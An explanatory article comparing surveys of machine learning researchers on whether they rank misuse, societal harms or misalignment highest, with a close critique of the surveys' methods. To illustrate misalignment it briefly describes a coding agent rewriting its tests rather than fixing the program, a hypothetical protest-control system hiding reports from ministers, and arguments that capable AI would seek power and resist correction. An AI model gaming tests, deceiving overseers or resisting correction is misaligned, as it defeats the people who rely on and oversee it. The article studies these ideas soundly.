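# Why machine learning researchers rank misuse and societal harms above misalignment

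## What is being compared when researchers rank the risks of AI?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It produced the chatbots, image generators and software agents of the 2020s, and several groups have surveyed its researchers about the harm such systems might do. The respondents have generally worried more about false information, authoritarian control and inequality than about AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended.

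Much of the evidence comes from two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses to a survey that University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. Both surveys predate the wide use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

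### Three kinds of harm

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, such as fraud, propaganda, repression or weapons. A criminal who clones a woman's voice and calls her parents to demand a ransom misuses a speech model, and the model does exactly what the criminal asks.

Societal harm comes from the wide use of AI without anyone intending it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists two examples in separate categories: inequality caused by widespread use of AI, for instance through the automation of jobs, and personalised AI-generated misinformation that pollutes the information supply, so that people see only what matches their beliefs. A smaller case is recruitment software that learns from a firm's past decisions and rejects women because the firm used to, even if nobody there wants it to.

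Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company that wants a working program might tell a coding agent to make the program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Survey questions usually concern the same failure in systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

The comparison between misuse and misalignment depends on how misalignment is defined. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, applies the word to systems that act against the goals of designers or users "or ethical standards", as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use a narrower definition, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The voice-cloning model is aligned in the narrow sense and arguably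 misaligned in the wide one, so only the narrow sense separates misuse from misalignment.

"Misuse" is also ambiguous. O'Donovan and colleagues call deliberate harm "malicious use" and keep "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use. But their example of "misuse" is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, the survey's main coder, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents gave a specific case, so it was often unclear whether they meant intentional harm.

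Some cases involve more than one kind of risk. Suppose a government buys an AI system to suppress street protests, which is misuse. The developers have trained the system to lower the number of protests in the official record, and it learns to hide reports of unrest from ministers. The system is also misaligned, because it pursues a goal the government never had. If people across the country then stop believing any public information, that is a societal harm too.

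Researchers who sort risks into categories often run into this overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separate the deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks from "dangerous capabilities", which might do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, but they concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. *Position* (2026) adds that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods, for example to build censorship tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's paper centres on the possibility that success at alignment may raise the risk of misuse, because a would-be dictator needs a system that follows orders. The protest-control system involves both misuse and misalignment, since it obeys orders to carry out a crackdown but is not honest with the people who gave them.

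Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It is defined by the scale of the harm, so any of the three kinds of risk can be existential. A group that releases an engineered virus commits misuse and might kill everyone, while the agent that rewrites its tests is misaligned but threatens nobody. A survey figure for existential risk therefore does not directly measure concern about misalignment, and the UCL team counted "existential risk" and "alignment and control" separately.

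### The argument for worrying about misalignment

The argument that misalignment could cause a catastrophe is roughly as follows. Developers will build systems that surpass people at most mental work and pursue goals over long periods. Human values are very hard to specify, so some of those goals will differ from what people wanted. Whatever its goal, such a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it has a reason to seek power and resist correction. If it is capable enough to overcome human opposition, people could permanently lose control of their future or die out.

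Power-seeking is behaviour by which a system gains or keeps control over resources, people or its own operation. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

The argument assumes that future AI will pursue goals over long periods, that the goals may be wrong, and that it may seek power or resist correction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that they presuppose goal pursuit in artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI superior to people in virtually every mental capacity. For readers who doubt this, they suggest letting the term cover only goal-directed agents, and add that developers have strong incentives to build agents rather than tools. They also address objections to the later steps. Sharadin objects that extreme amounts of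 power generally promote a goal no better than moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this fails for open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of competing habits instead of one coherent goal. They reply that any system able to plan would still notice that power is useful. They claim only that the argument is credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

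AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) showed some respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the misalignment argument, which doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Russell imagines a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values because the objective doesn't constrain them. For example, a factory controller scored only on output and cost might drain the river that cools the machines, if the objective leaves out the water level.

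This part of the argument applies even to ordinary scheduling software. Russell's other step introduces the premises about agency, claiming that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to preserve itself and acquire resources. A respondent could accept the point about the river and reject the one about self-preservation, but would still have to give a single answer about the importance of the whole argument.

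### Four ways to produce a ranking

AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents to rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Two of the scenarios describe misalignment. In one, a powerful system whose goals are "not set right" causes a catastrophe. In the other, systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in making decisions. The rest describe misuse or societal harm, although "AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends" doesn't specify who or what is responsible, so it could also describe misalignment.

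The ranking sorts the scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Respondents may give all eleven the top mark, so the scale measures how much concern each risk attracts without making them choose between risks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the survey paper, point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) separates them with two sliders for each risk, one for its likelihood in the next decade or two and the other for its impact, from negligible to catastrophic.

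Ticking boxes on a list is less demanding. The UCL team took their list from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which in 2023 asked adults how AI could have a negative impact on their own life and let them choose as many answers as they liked. The UCL team asked about "people's lives" instead. A tick means that the respondent accepts a harm as possible. All ticks count equally, so worse customer service counts for as much as cybercrime. A harm that is missing from the list cannot be counted.

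The UCL team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 answers. After automatic sorting failed, one researcher grouped a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the team refined these into 51 codes and assigned up to three to each answer. Because the question asks for only one worry, it measures what respondents prioritize, or perhaps just what comes to mind first, and a risk that every respondent ranked second would get no mentions.

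The remaining method is to ask for a probability. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and others got one limited to the next 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, assigning the versions at random lets researchers check whether views are consistent across wordings.

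A probability measures how likely a person thinks an event is, not how much attention it deserves now. It also yields a ranking only when the same people give probabilities for other risks, which AI Impacts did not collect for its eleven scenarios. Saeri and colleagues came closer to this in late 2025. They asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at each level of severity within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and may revise their ratings.

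O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, but still consider them well placed to make educated guesses.

### Who the respondents are

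In both large surveys, "researcher" in practice means someone who has written a paper. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one journal. They reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50, and got responses from 15%. The UCL team invited people who had posted papers in four AI-related subject categories on arXiv, a repository for papers before or without formal publication, between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment, and 7.6% responded. Their sample is broader because it includes engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry or the public sector.

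Both samples therefore include company staff, but only those who have published, which excludes engineers at secretive laboratories who have never been named on a paper.

Other gaps are debatable. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and speculates that junior people are more likely to reply. The second point has some support, since AI Impacts found that authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. But seniority made little difference to how they judged the chance of extremely bad outcomes.

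AI safety specialists study how advanced systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Surveys of them draw their samples from different lists. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* describes two such surveys. For one, the organiser asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind and other organisations to pass the questionnaire to colleagues who research long-term AI topics, and 44 of about 117 people replied. The other went to 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, of whom 75 replied. People in such samples have chosen the subject, many presumably because it already worried them.

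In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked safety researchers and other AI experts the same questions, but only about 9% of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety researchers knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" far better than academics and engineers did, but knew some of the harder concepts of ordinary machine learning slightly less well. The two groups also overlap, because a safety researcher who publishes at a leading conference can be included in the AI Impacts sample.

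### Proposed explanations for the ranking

Several explanations could account for the low position of misalignment, and more than one may be true.

- The questions may produce part of the gap, through the choice of format, the wording of the items and the way coders group the answers.
- A low rank may hide a fairly high estimate of the danger. A researcher can think a catastrophe from misalignment quite possible and still name fraud as the greater worry.
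- Researchers may reject the agentic premises. Field contrasts a view of AI as a "controllable tool" with one of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", and O'Donovan and colleagues think that most researchers regard AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.
- Researchers may worry most about what they know. Fraud and bias are familiar from work and the news, whereas many have never met the arguments about misalignment.
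- They may be thinking over shorter periods. Someone who expects AGI only in several decades can leave its dangers for later.
- Workplace and values may shape the answers. The UCL team compared universities with firms because it expected their different incentives to affect what people worry about, and it expected marginalised groups of researchers to set different priorities from their colleagues.

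## How large is the gap in the surveys?

Misalignment ranks well below the top in both large surveys, but not last. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey placed its two misalignment scenarios seventh and tenth out of eleven. When the UCL team asked for a single worry, 4.0% of the answers concerned alignment and control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use. The widest gap is between misalignment and deliberate misuse. Societal harms are spread across the whole ranking, and several fall below misalignment.

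### The eleven scenarios of October 2023

Grace and colleagues ran their survey from 5 to 24 October 2023 and put the scenario question to a random subset of 1,345 respondents. Of these, 86% had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about false information, such as deepfakes, and 79% about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. It was 71% for economic inequality.

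Grace and colleagues order all eleven scenarios in a chart "from most to least extreme concern". The more drastic of the two misalignment scenarios, "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", ranks seventh, just below bias that makes unjust situations worse and just above people spending less time with one another. The other misalignment scenario, about a reduced human role in decisions, ranks tenth, above only the prospect that people will struggle to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work.

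The published percentages cover only the top five scenarios and the ninth, but they allow a rough estimate of the rest. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that six scenarios drew substantial or extreme concern from more than half of respondents. These are the top five and probably bias, which is sixth in the chart. The ninth scenario, near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless, drew that level of concern from 47%. If the shares fall in roughly the same order as the chart, the figure for the misalignment catastrophe is between 47% and 50%. The figure for the tenth scenario would be between 30% and 47%, since every scenario exceeded 30%.

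By that estimate, the misalignment catastrophe trails false information by 36 to 39 percentage points and engineered viruses by about 25. The estimate could be off by several points because the chart isn't ordered exactly by share. The scenario about dangerous tools is one place below inequality despite having a larger share (73% against 71%), so the chart may be sorted by "extreme" answers alone or by some average. Even so, probably close to half of these researchers thought that a catastrophe from badly set goals deserved serious concern over the next thirty years.

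When the scenarios are grouped by kind, the three that most clearly describe misuse (false information, authoritarian control and dangerous tools) rank first, third and fifth, for an average of 3. The five societal harms rank fourth, sixth, eighth, ninth and eleventh, averaging 7.6, and the two misalignment scenarios average 8.5. These averages are crude because there are so few scenarios, but they suggest that misalignment ranks far below misuse and only slightly below societal harms.

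Respondents also worried about severe harms. An engineered virus could kill far more people than most of the other scenarios could, and 73% thought that dangerous groups making such tools deserved serious concern. The size of the potential disaster alone therefore cannot explain misalignment's rank. It may matter more that the virus scenario has a human culprit.

The list may have left out some respondents' worries. Only 115 people added their own "other" scenario, and 75% of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern.

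It is harder to judge how well these ratings represent the field. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who answered the survey with 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and women were 66% as common. Most of the personal characteristics they checked had no significant link to views about when "high-level machine intelligence" (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would arrive or how well it would turn out. This is reassuring, but they checked only forecasts, not the scenario ratings.

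### What the UCL respondents ticked and wrote

The UCL survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Three quarters of the respondents had jobs that mostly involved AI. They worked in 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), though the questionnaire was only in English.

Most respondents ticked disinformation (77%), the use of data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%) from the list of possible harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same three at the top among the British adults the ONS surveyed in 2023. The two groups differ from fourth place on, where researchers put reduced social interaction and the public put worse customer service.

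The researchers and the British public picked out the same dangers, even though the researchers were much more optimistic about AI as a whole. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

Grace and colleagues noticed a similar match between their results and public opinion. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 citizens in which 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. This was the most common concern in the poll, and the figure was almost the same among the researchers they surveyed. The reasons for ranking false information first are therefore not unique to people who build AI.

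In answers to the open question about a single greatest worry, misalignment has a smaller share but ranks no lower. Of the 3,718 answers, 10.6% concerned malicious use, 9.9% "misuse" (incorrect or inappropriate use), 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Alignment and control, at 4.0%, tied for ninth with privacy, regulation and the poor performance of AI systems. Existential risk was sixteenth, at 3.4%.

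Malicious use was the most common category, but nearly nine in ten researchers wrote about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize the small share for existential risk, which they present as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative dangers in AI safety. By the same measure, inequality (3.8%) and the concentration of power in a few companies (3.9%) would also look like minor concerns. Both are just below alignment and control (4.0%), although the difference between 4.0% and 3.8% is about seven answers and is not meaningful.

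Two of the categories that rank above alignment concern how people talk about AI. Public misunderstanding accounts for 5.4% of the answers and hype for 5.1%. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, as though they lived in a science fiction film.

The gap narrows if existential risk counts towards misalignment. O'Donovan and colleagues illustrate existential risk with the answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which describes a misaligned system. Together the two categories cover at most 7.4% of answers, about the same as jobs, and less if the coders gave some answers both labels. Malicious use and "misuse" together cover at most 20.5%, so the ratio of misuse to misalignment is still close to three to one.

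### The rankings side by side

The table shows each concern's rank, followed by its share where available. For the AI Impacts survey, the ranks follow the order in its chart, and the shares are the percentages of respondents who expressed substantial or extreme concern. A dash means the concern has no close match in that column.

| Concern | AI Impacts, October 2023 (11 scenarios) | UCL, June–July 2024 (top four ticked harms) | UCL, June–July 2024 (one greatest worry) |
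|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 1st, 86% | 1st, 77% | 3rd, 8.8% |
| Manipulation of opinion | 2nd, 79% | – | joint 25th, 1.9% |
| Authoritarian control | 3rd, 73% | – | – |
| Inequality | 4th, 71% | – | joint 14th, 3.8% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools | 5th, 73% | – | – |
| Malicious use in general | – | – | 1st, 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | – | – | 2nd, 9.9% |
| Data used without consent, or privacy | – | 2nd, 65% | joint 9th, 4.0% |
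| Cybercrime | – | 3rd, 59% | – |
| Bias | 6th | – | 8th, 4.5% |
| Less contact between people | 8th | 4th | – |
| Loss of work | 9th, 47% | – | 4th, 7.1% |
| Misalignment | 7th and 10th | – | joint 9th, 4.0% |
| Existential risk | – | – | 16th, 3.4% |

False information is the only concern near the top in all three columns. Deliberate harm ranks high in the AI Impacts list. The broad category of malicious use leads the UCL answers, but few of those answers named narrower kinds such as manipulation (1.9%) or fraud (0.9%). Misalignment is in the middle or lower half of the AI Impacts list and well below the top concerns in the UCL answers. These findings are fairly solid because the surveys agree on them despite using different samples and questions.

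The surveys disagree most about societal harm. In the AI Impacts survey, 71% of respondents were seriously concerned about inequality, while under 4% of UCL respondents named it as their greatest worry. In a separate question, a large majority of the UCL respondents still agreed that they worried about some members of the public suffering more from AI than others.

Job loss moves the other way, from ninth place to fourth. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts described an extreme case, in which nearly all labour is automated and most people lose their economic power, while a UCL respondent could simply write "unemployment". Grace and colleagues likewise suggest that concern about jobs varies so much between polls because more drastic scenarios seem less likely. If they are right, the same effect should also lower the rating of a scenario that ends in catastrophe.

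The surveys therefore support the claim that researchers rank misuse above misalignment better than the claim that they rank societal harms above it too. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers ranked inequality and bias above misalignment, but not job loss as the survey described it. In the UCL survey, they ranked concerns about jobs above alignment and put inequality level with it.

### Before 2023

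Earlier surveys provide more evidence about support for safety research than about how researchers rank particular risks. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 AI governance survey of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents rated how much the field should prioritize AI safety relative to the present, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more", and 68% wanted more. On average, they described themselves as moderately familiar with AI safety.

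Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". The last part is close to alignment, but "more robust" also covers work on any system that breaks down under unusual conditions, such as a vision model that fails in fog. A respondent could therefore want far more safety research without thinking about systems with goals of their own.

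The AI Impacts surveys have asked a similar question since 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Since the 2019 figure was already 68%, most of the rise seems to have come before 2020, well ahead of ChatGPT's release. The comparison is loose because the samples and definitions differ.

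In 2023 Grace and colleagues also tested whether mentioning a familiar societal harm would increase support for safety research. All respondents saw four examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks, and a random half saw a fifth, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference to support for safety research (*p* = 0.56).

The questions about Russell's version of the misalignment argument allow a more direct comparison. In 2023, 54% of respondents said the argument points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think the problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The scenario ratings show much the same pattern, with many respondents taking misalignment seriously but few putting it ahead of everything else.

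### Newer surveys

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", emphasizes safety and earlier dates for advanced AI. The sample was smaller than the previous year's 2,778. Like the UCL survey, this round came before AI agents were widely used.

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

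The rise from 35% to over half is not a measured trend, because the two questions differ and the people who answered them may differ too. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show which risks people fear, since a researcher might want a pause because of engineered viruses, lost jobs or systems that escape control. Still, the headline's pairing of self-improving systems with catastrophic risk differs greatly from the concern about deepfakes that led the list in 2023, and the order of the eleven scenarios may well change if researchers rate them again.

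## How much of the ranking comes from the way the questions were asked?

The way the two teams asked their questions and counted the answers explains part of the size of the gap between misuse and misalignment, but probably not why misuse ranks higher. It comes out above misalignment both on a rating scale and in free-text answers, and those two formats tend to distort opinion in opposite ways. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on how coders group the answers and perhaps on how drastic each scenario sounds.

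### Ratings and single answers

The same opinions can produce a tie in one question format and a nine-to-one gap in another. Suppose 100 researchers all think fraud and misalignment deserve substantial concern, and 90 of them worry slightly more about fraud. Both risks would score 100% on the AI Impacts scale. If someone instead asked each researcher for the one thing that worries them most, 90 would write about fraud and 10 about misalignment.

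Rating scales understate differences in priority, which single-answer questions exaggerate. The published figures combine "substantial" and "extreme" concern, so a researcher who thinks about misalignment every day and is moderately bothered by fraud may count equally towards both.

The two results for misalignment, close to half in one survey and 4.0% in the UCL survey, are compatible because the UCL question does not measure how many researchers worry about alignment.

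The AI Impacts list is the best evidence that the ranking is not just a product of the single-answer format. A second or third worry counts in full on that list, so misalignment should have risen towards the top if the format were the whole explanation, but it came seventh and tenth of eleven.

The UCL format was also a little less strict than the question suggests, because many people wrote about more than one thing and some second worries were counted. The shares that O'Donovan and colleagues report for their codes add up to about 137%, an average of roughly 1.4 codes per answer. However, 542 of the 4,260 respondents (13%) left the box empty, and nobody knows whether they had no worries, had too many to choose from or just wanted to finish.

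A better format would ask each person to put their top three or five risks in order. Neither team did this.

### Was misalignment on the UCL list?

The UCL list of harms to tick is weak evidence of how researchers rank misalignment, because none of the five options that O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, from disinformation to worse customer service, involves a system with the wrong goals. The ONS's original question was about people's own lives, so an option about a system escaping human control would have been odd.

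If the list had no option for misalignment, its absence from the top answers reflects what the ONS chose to list in 2023, not what researchers think. If there was one, it finished fifth or lower. Either way, the 77% who ticked disinformation shouldn't count as evidence that researchers rank it above misalignment. The evidence that researchers rank misalignment lower comes from the eleven AI Impacts scenarios and the UCL free-text answers.

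### Counting the free-text answers

The UCL team emphasizes a figure of 3% for existential risk. That figure is accurate for one of the team's codes, but at least four other codes contain answers that could be about misalignment.

| UCL code | Share of answers | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
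| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |
| Sum | 12.0% | |

The sum is an upper bound, because coders could assign up to three codes to each answer. An answer saying that a superintelligence might slip out of control and kill everyone could count three times, under alignment, existential risk and advanced AI. If every answer in the four smaller groups also had the alignment code, the true share would be 4.0%. Between 149 and 446 of the 3,718 answers therefore fall into this wider group.

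The matching upper bound for malicious use and the UCL team's "misuse" code is 20.5%, but here the paper's figures also give a lower bound. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers received at least one of four codes: malicious use, "misuse", overuse and uncritical use. Overuse and uncritical use together cover at most 6.3% of answers, so at least about 18% mentioned malicious use or "misuse".

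Misuse therefore gets roughly 18% to 20.5%, and misalignment 4% to 12%. Misuse stays ahead even if every doubtful case is counted as misalignment, but its share could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5 times as large.

The order reverses only if we leave out the UCL team's "misuse" code because it officially covers incorrect use and not deliberate harm. Malicious use alone, at 10.6%, is below the 12.0% ceiling for misalignment. But that ceiling assumes that almost no answer carried two of the five codes, and it includes answers that have little to do with misalignment. The team's sample answer for "advanced AI" is only that AGI is the most interesting one, and a loss of meaning through automation is a societal harm. Counting malicious use as broadly would add manipulation (1.9%), fraud (0.9%) and perhaps the part of misinformation (8.8%) that people spread on purpose.

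Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also says that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team preferred hand coding because people who knew the debates of summer 2024 could catch distinctions that software missed. This is reasonable, but a team with other interests might have categorized the same answers differently. For instance, it might have used a single code for "AI acts against human wishes" and split malicious use into crime, war and surveillance. Each of those three could then have ranked below misalignment, even though the respondents' answers were the same.

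A few answers avoid the problem because the respondent compared the risks directly. In the sample answer for malicious use, the respondent says they worry about how people use much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue like the two they name from films. Regrouping the codes would not change what this person ranks first. It is unknown how many others would have agreed if asked.

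### How drastic each scenario sounds

AI Impacts asked about scenarios that differ widely in how much has to go wrong. The top-ranked scenario, "AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes", was already true in October 2023 and has no minimum level of damage. A respondent can rate it a substantial concern because of one faked video in one election. The seventh-ranked, "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", requires a powerful system, wrong goals and a catastrophe, so anyone who doubts one of the three has a reason to rate it lower.

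The misuse scenario closest to the misalignment one is about dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses. It ends when the group has made the tool, while the misalignment scenario ends with the catastrophe. This difference could explain part of the gap of about 25 points between them.

A fair pair of items would differ only in the cause of the harm. The table gives an invented example with two levels of severity.

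| Cause | Harm of any size | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse AI | Criminals use AI agents to delete a company's files | A group uses AI to make and release a virus that kills a million people |
| AI pursues the wrong goal | AI agents delete a company's files, which nobody wanted | An AI system with a goal nobody gave it makes and releases a virus that kills a million people |

Researchers would assign the four items at random and give them all the same time period. Comparing the two items in a column would then show how much more people worry about misuse when the damage is equal, while comparing the two in a row would show how much the severity of the wording matters. Some respondents would still rate the last item low because they think no AI system could do that by itself, but this would reflect their real opinion about AI rather than the way the question was asked.

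Neither team ran this test, so the effect of severity has to be guessed from weaker evidence, which is mixed. Grace and colleagues explain the results of polls on job loss partly by the severity of the wording, but the results only partly fit that explanation. Their own drastic scenario drew the least concern, at 47%, against 50% in a YouGov poll and 68% in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll. But the Harris question, about "mass unemployment", was more severe than YouGov's, about the "replacement of jobs", and it drew more concern. The polls were also of the public, who may differ from researchers.

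The AI Impacts list contains slight evidence of the opposite. Of its two misalignment scenarios, the one that ends in catastrophe ranks three places above the one in which systems with the wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions. Drastic wording can make an event seem less likely but more worrying if it happens, and a question about "concern" combines the two judgments. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

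Small changes of wording can greatly affect the answers in this survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the difference. In the questions on extinction, the version that names human inability to control AI as the cause drew a median of 10%, against 5% for the general version, although the general version includes that cause and every other. Mentioning the central mechanism of misalignment seems to have raised the answers.

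Confusion about the scenarios is a less likely problem. Respondents could mark any of the eleven "I don't understand", and Grace and colleagues excluded between 2 and 22 of about 1,345 answers per scenario for this reason. They had also tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students.

Misuse also came out ahead of misalignment in answers to the UCL free-text question, which contained no scenarios, so these complaints about severity don't apply to it. Unequal wording may well have widened the gap in the AI Impacts survey, but it can't have caused the gap in the UCL answers.

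### The dispute between the survey teams

The two teams have criticized each other's work in print. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts framed its survey in ways that "undermine the value of its findings". They object to treating researchers as forecasters, point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of framing risk or concern.

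Scientific American had reported similar complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Almost any answer, he said, could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed to funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

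Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers most of these criticisms in AI Impacts' FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and an average of 96% of the people shown an ordinary question answered it. If questions about extinction had put people off, many would probably have quit when they reached them. Grace says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. As for forecasting, she argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already rests on guesses about the future, and that researchers' guesses are better than unacknowledged ones.

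Her replies on drop-out are convincing. Her reply on funding is weaker, since people can share their funders' outlook without wanting to please them, and the choice of questions did reflect an interest in extinction. Dietterich's objection is sound for the question that assumes high-level machine intelligence, but the three direct questions about extinction don't assume it and refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". The version that names loss of control partly answers Van Erven's objection, though it still gives little detail about the mechanism.

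These criticisms do little to weaken the ranking of misuse above misalignment. Nine of the eleven scenarios in the AI Impacts survey are not explicitly about misalignment, so it is wrong to claim that the survey allowed no other framing of concern. According to AI Impacts, the half of respondents who rated the scenarios did so before the questionnaire first mentioned human extinction, so the extinction questions cannot have influenced those ratings. If the organisation's interests biased the survey, they presumably biased it towards misalignment, which still ranked low.

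Grace agrees with her critics about which risks researchers mention first. She lists uncertainty over which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents had in mind as one of the survey's weaknesses, and adds that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction. The teams disagree about how much attention a modest probability of extinction deserves.

### Who did not answer

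Grace's criticisms of the UCL survey concern its sample. She gives its response rate as 4%, while the UCL paper gives 7.6%, and both figures are correct. O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations. 7,595 people started the survey, 5,318 completed it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260. The 7.6% includes everyone who started, while the 4% includes only those whose answers the team analysed. The table uses the same three definitions (started, completed and analysed) for the AI Impacts survey, with rates based on the 18,459 working addresses that Grace and colleagues reached.

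| Stage | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as responses | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts' response rate is two to four times UCL's, depending on the definition. Excluding addresses that bounced raises its rate slightly, from 13.8% of all 20,066 addresses to 15.0%. It also counts anyone who answered at least one question, so it has more responses than finished surveys. The UCL free-text ranking is based on the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, or 3.7% of those invited.

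Grace also complains that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys and was not open about how it chose whom to invite. The 20% figure is right (1,058 of 5,318). O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked "yes" on the consent form. The complaint about invitations no longer applies, because their 2026 paper describes the selection in detail. They also note that a similar survey of AI scientists had a response rate of 8%.

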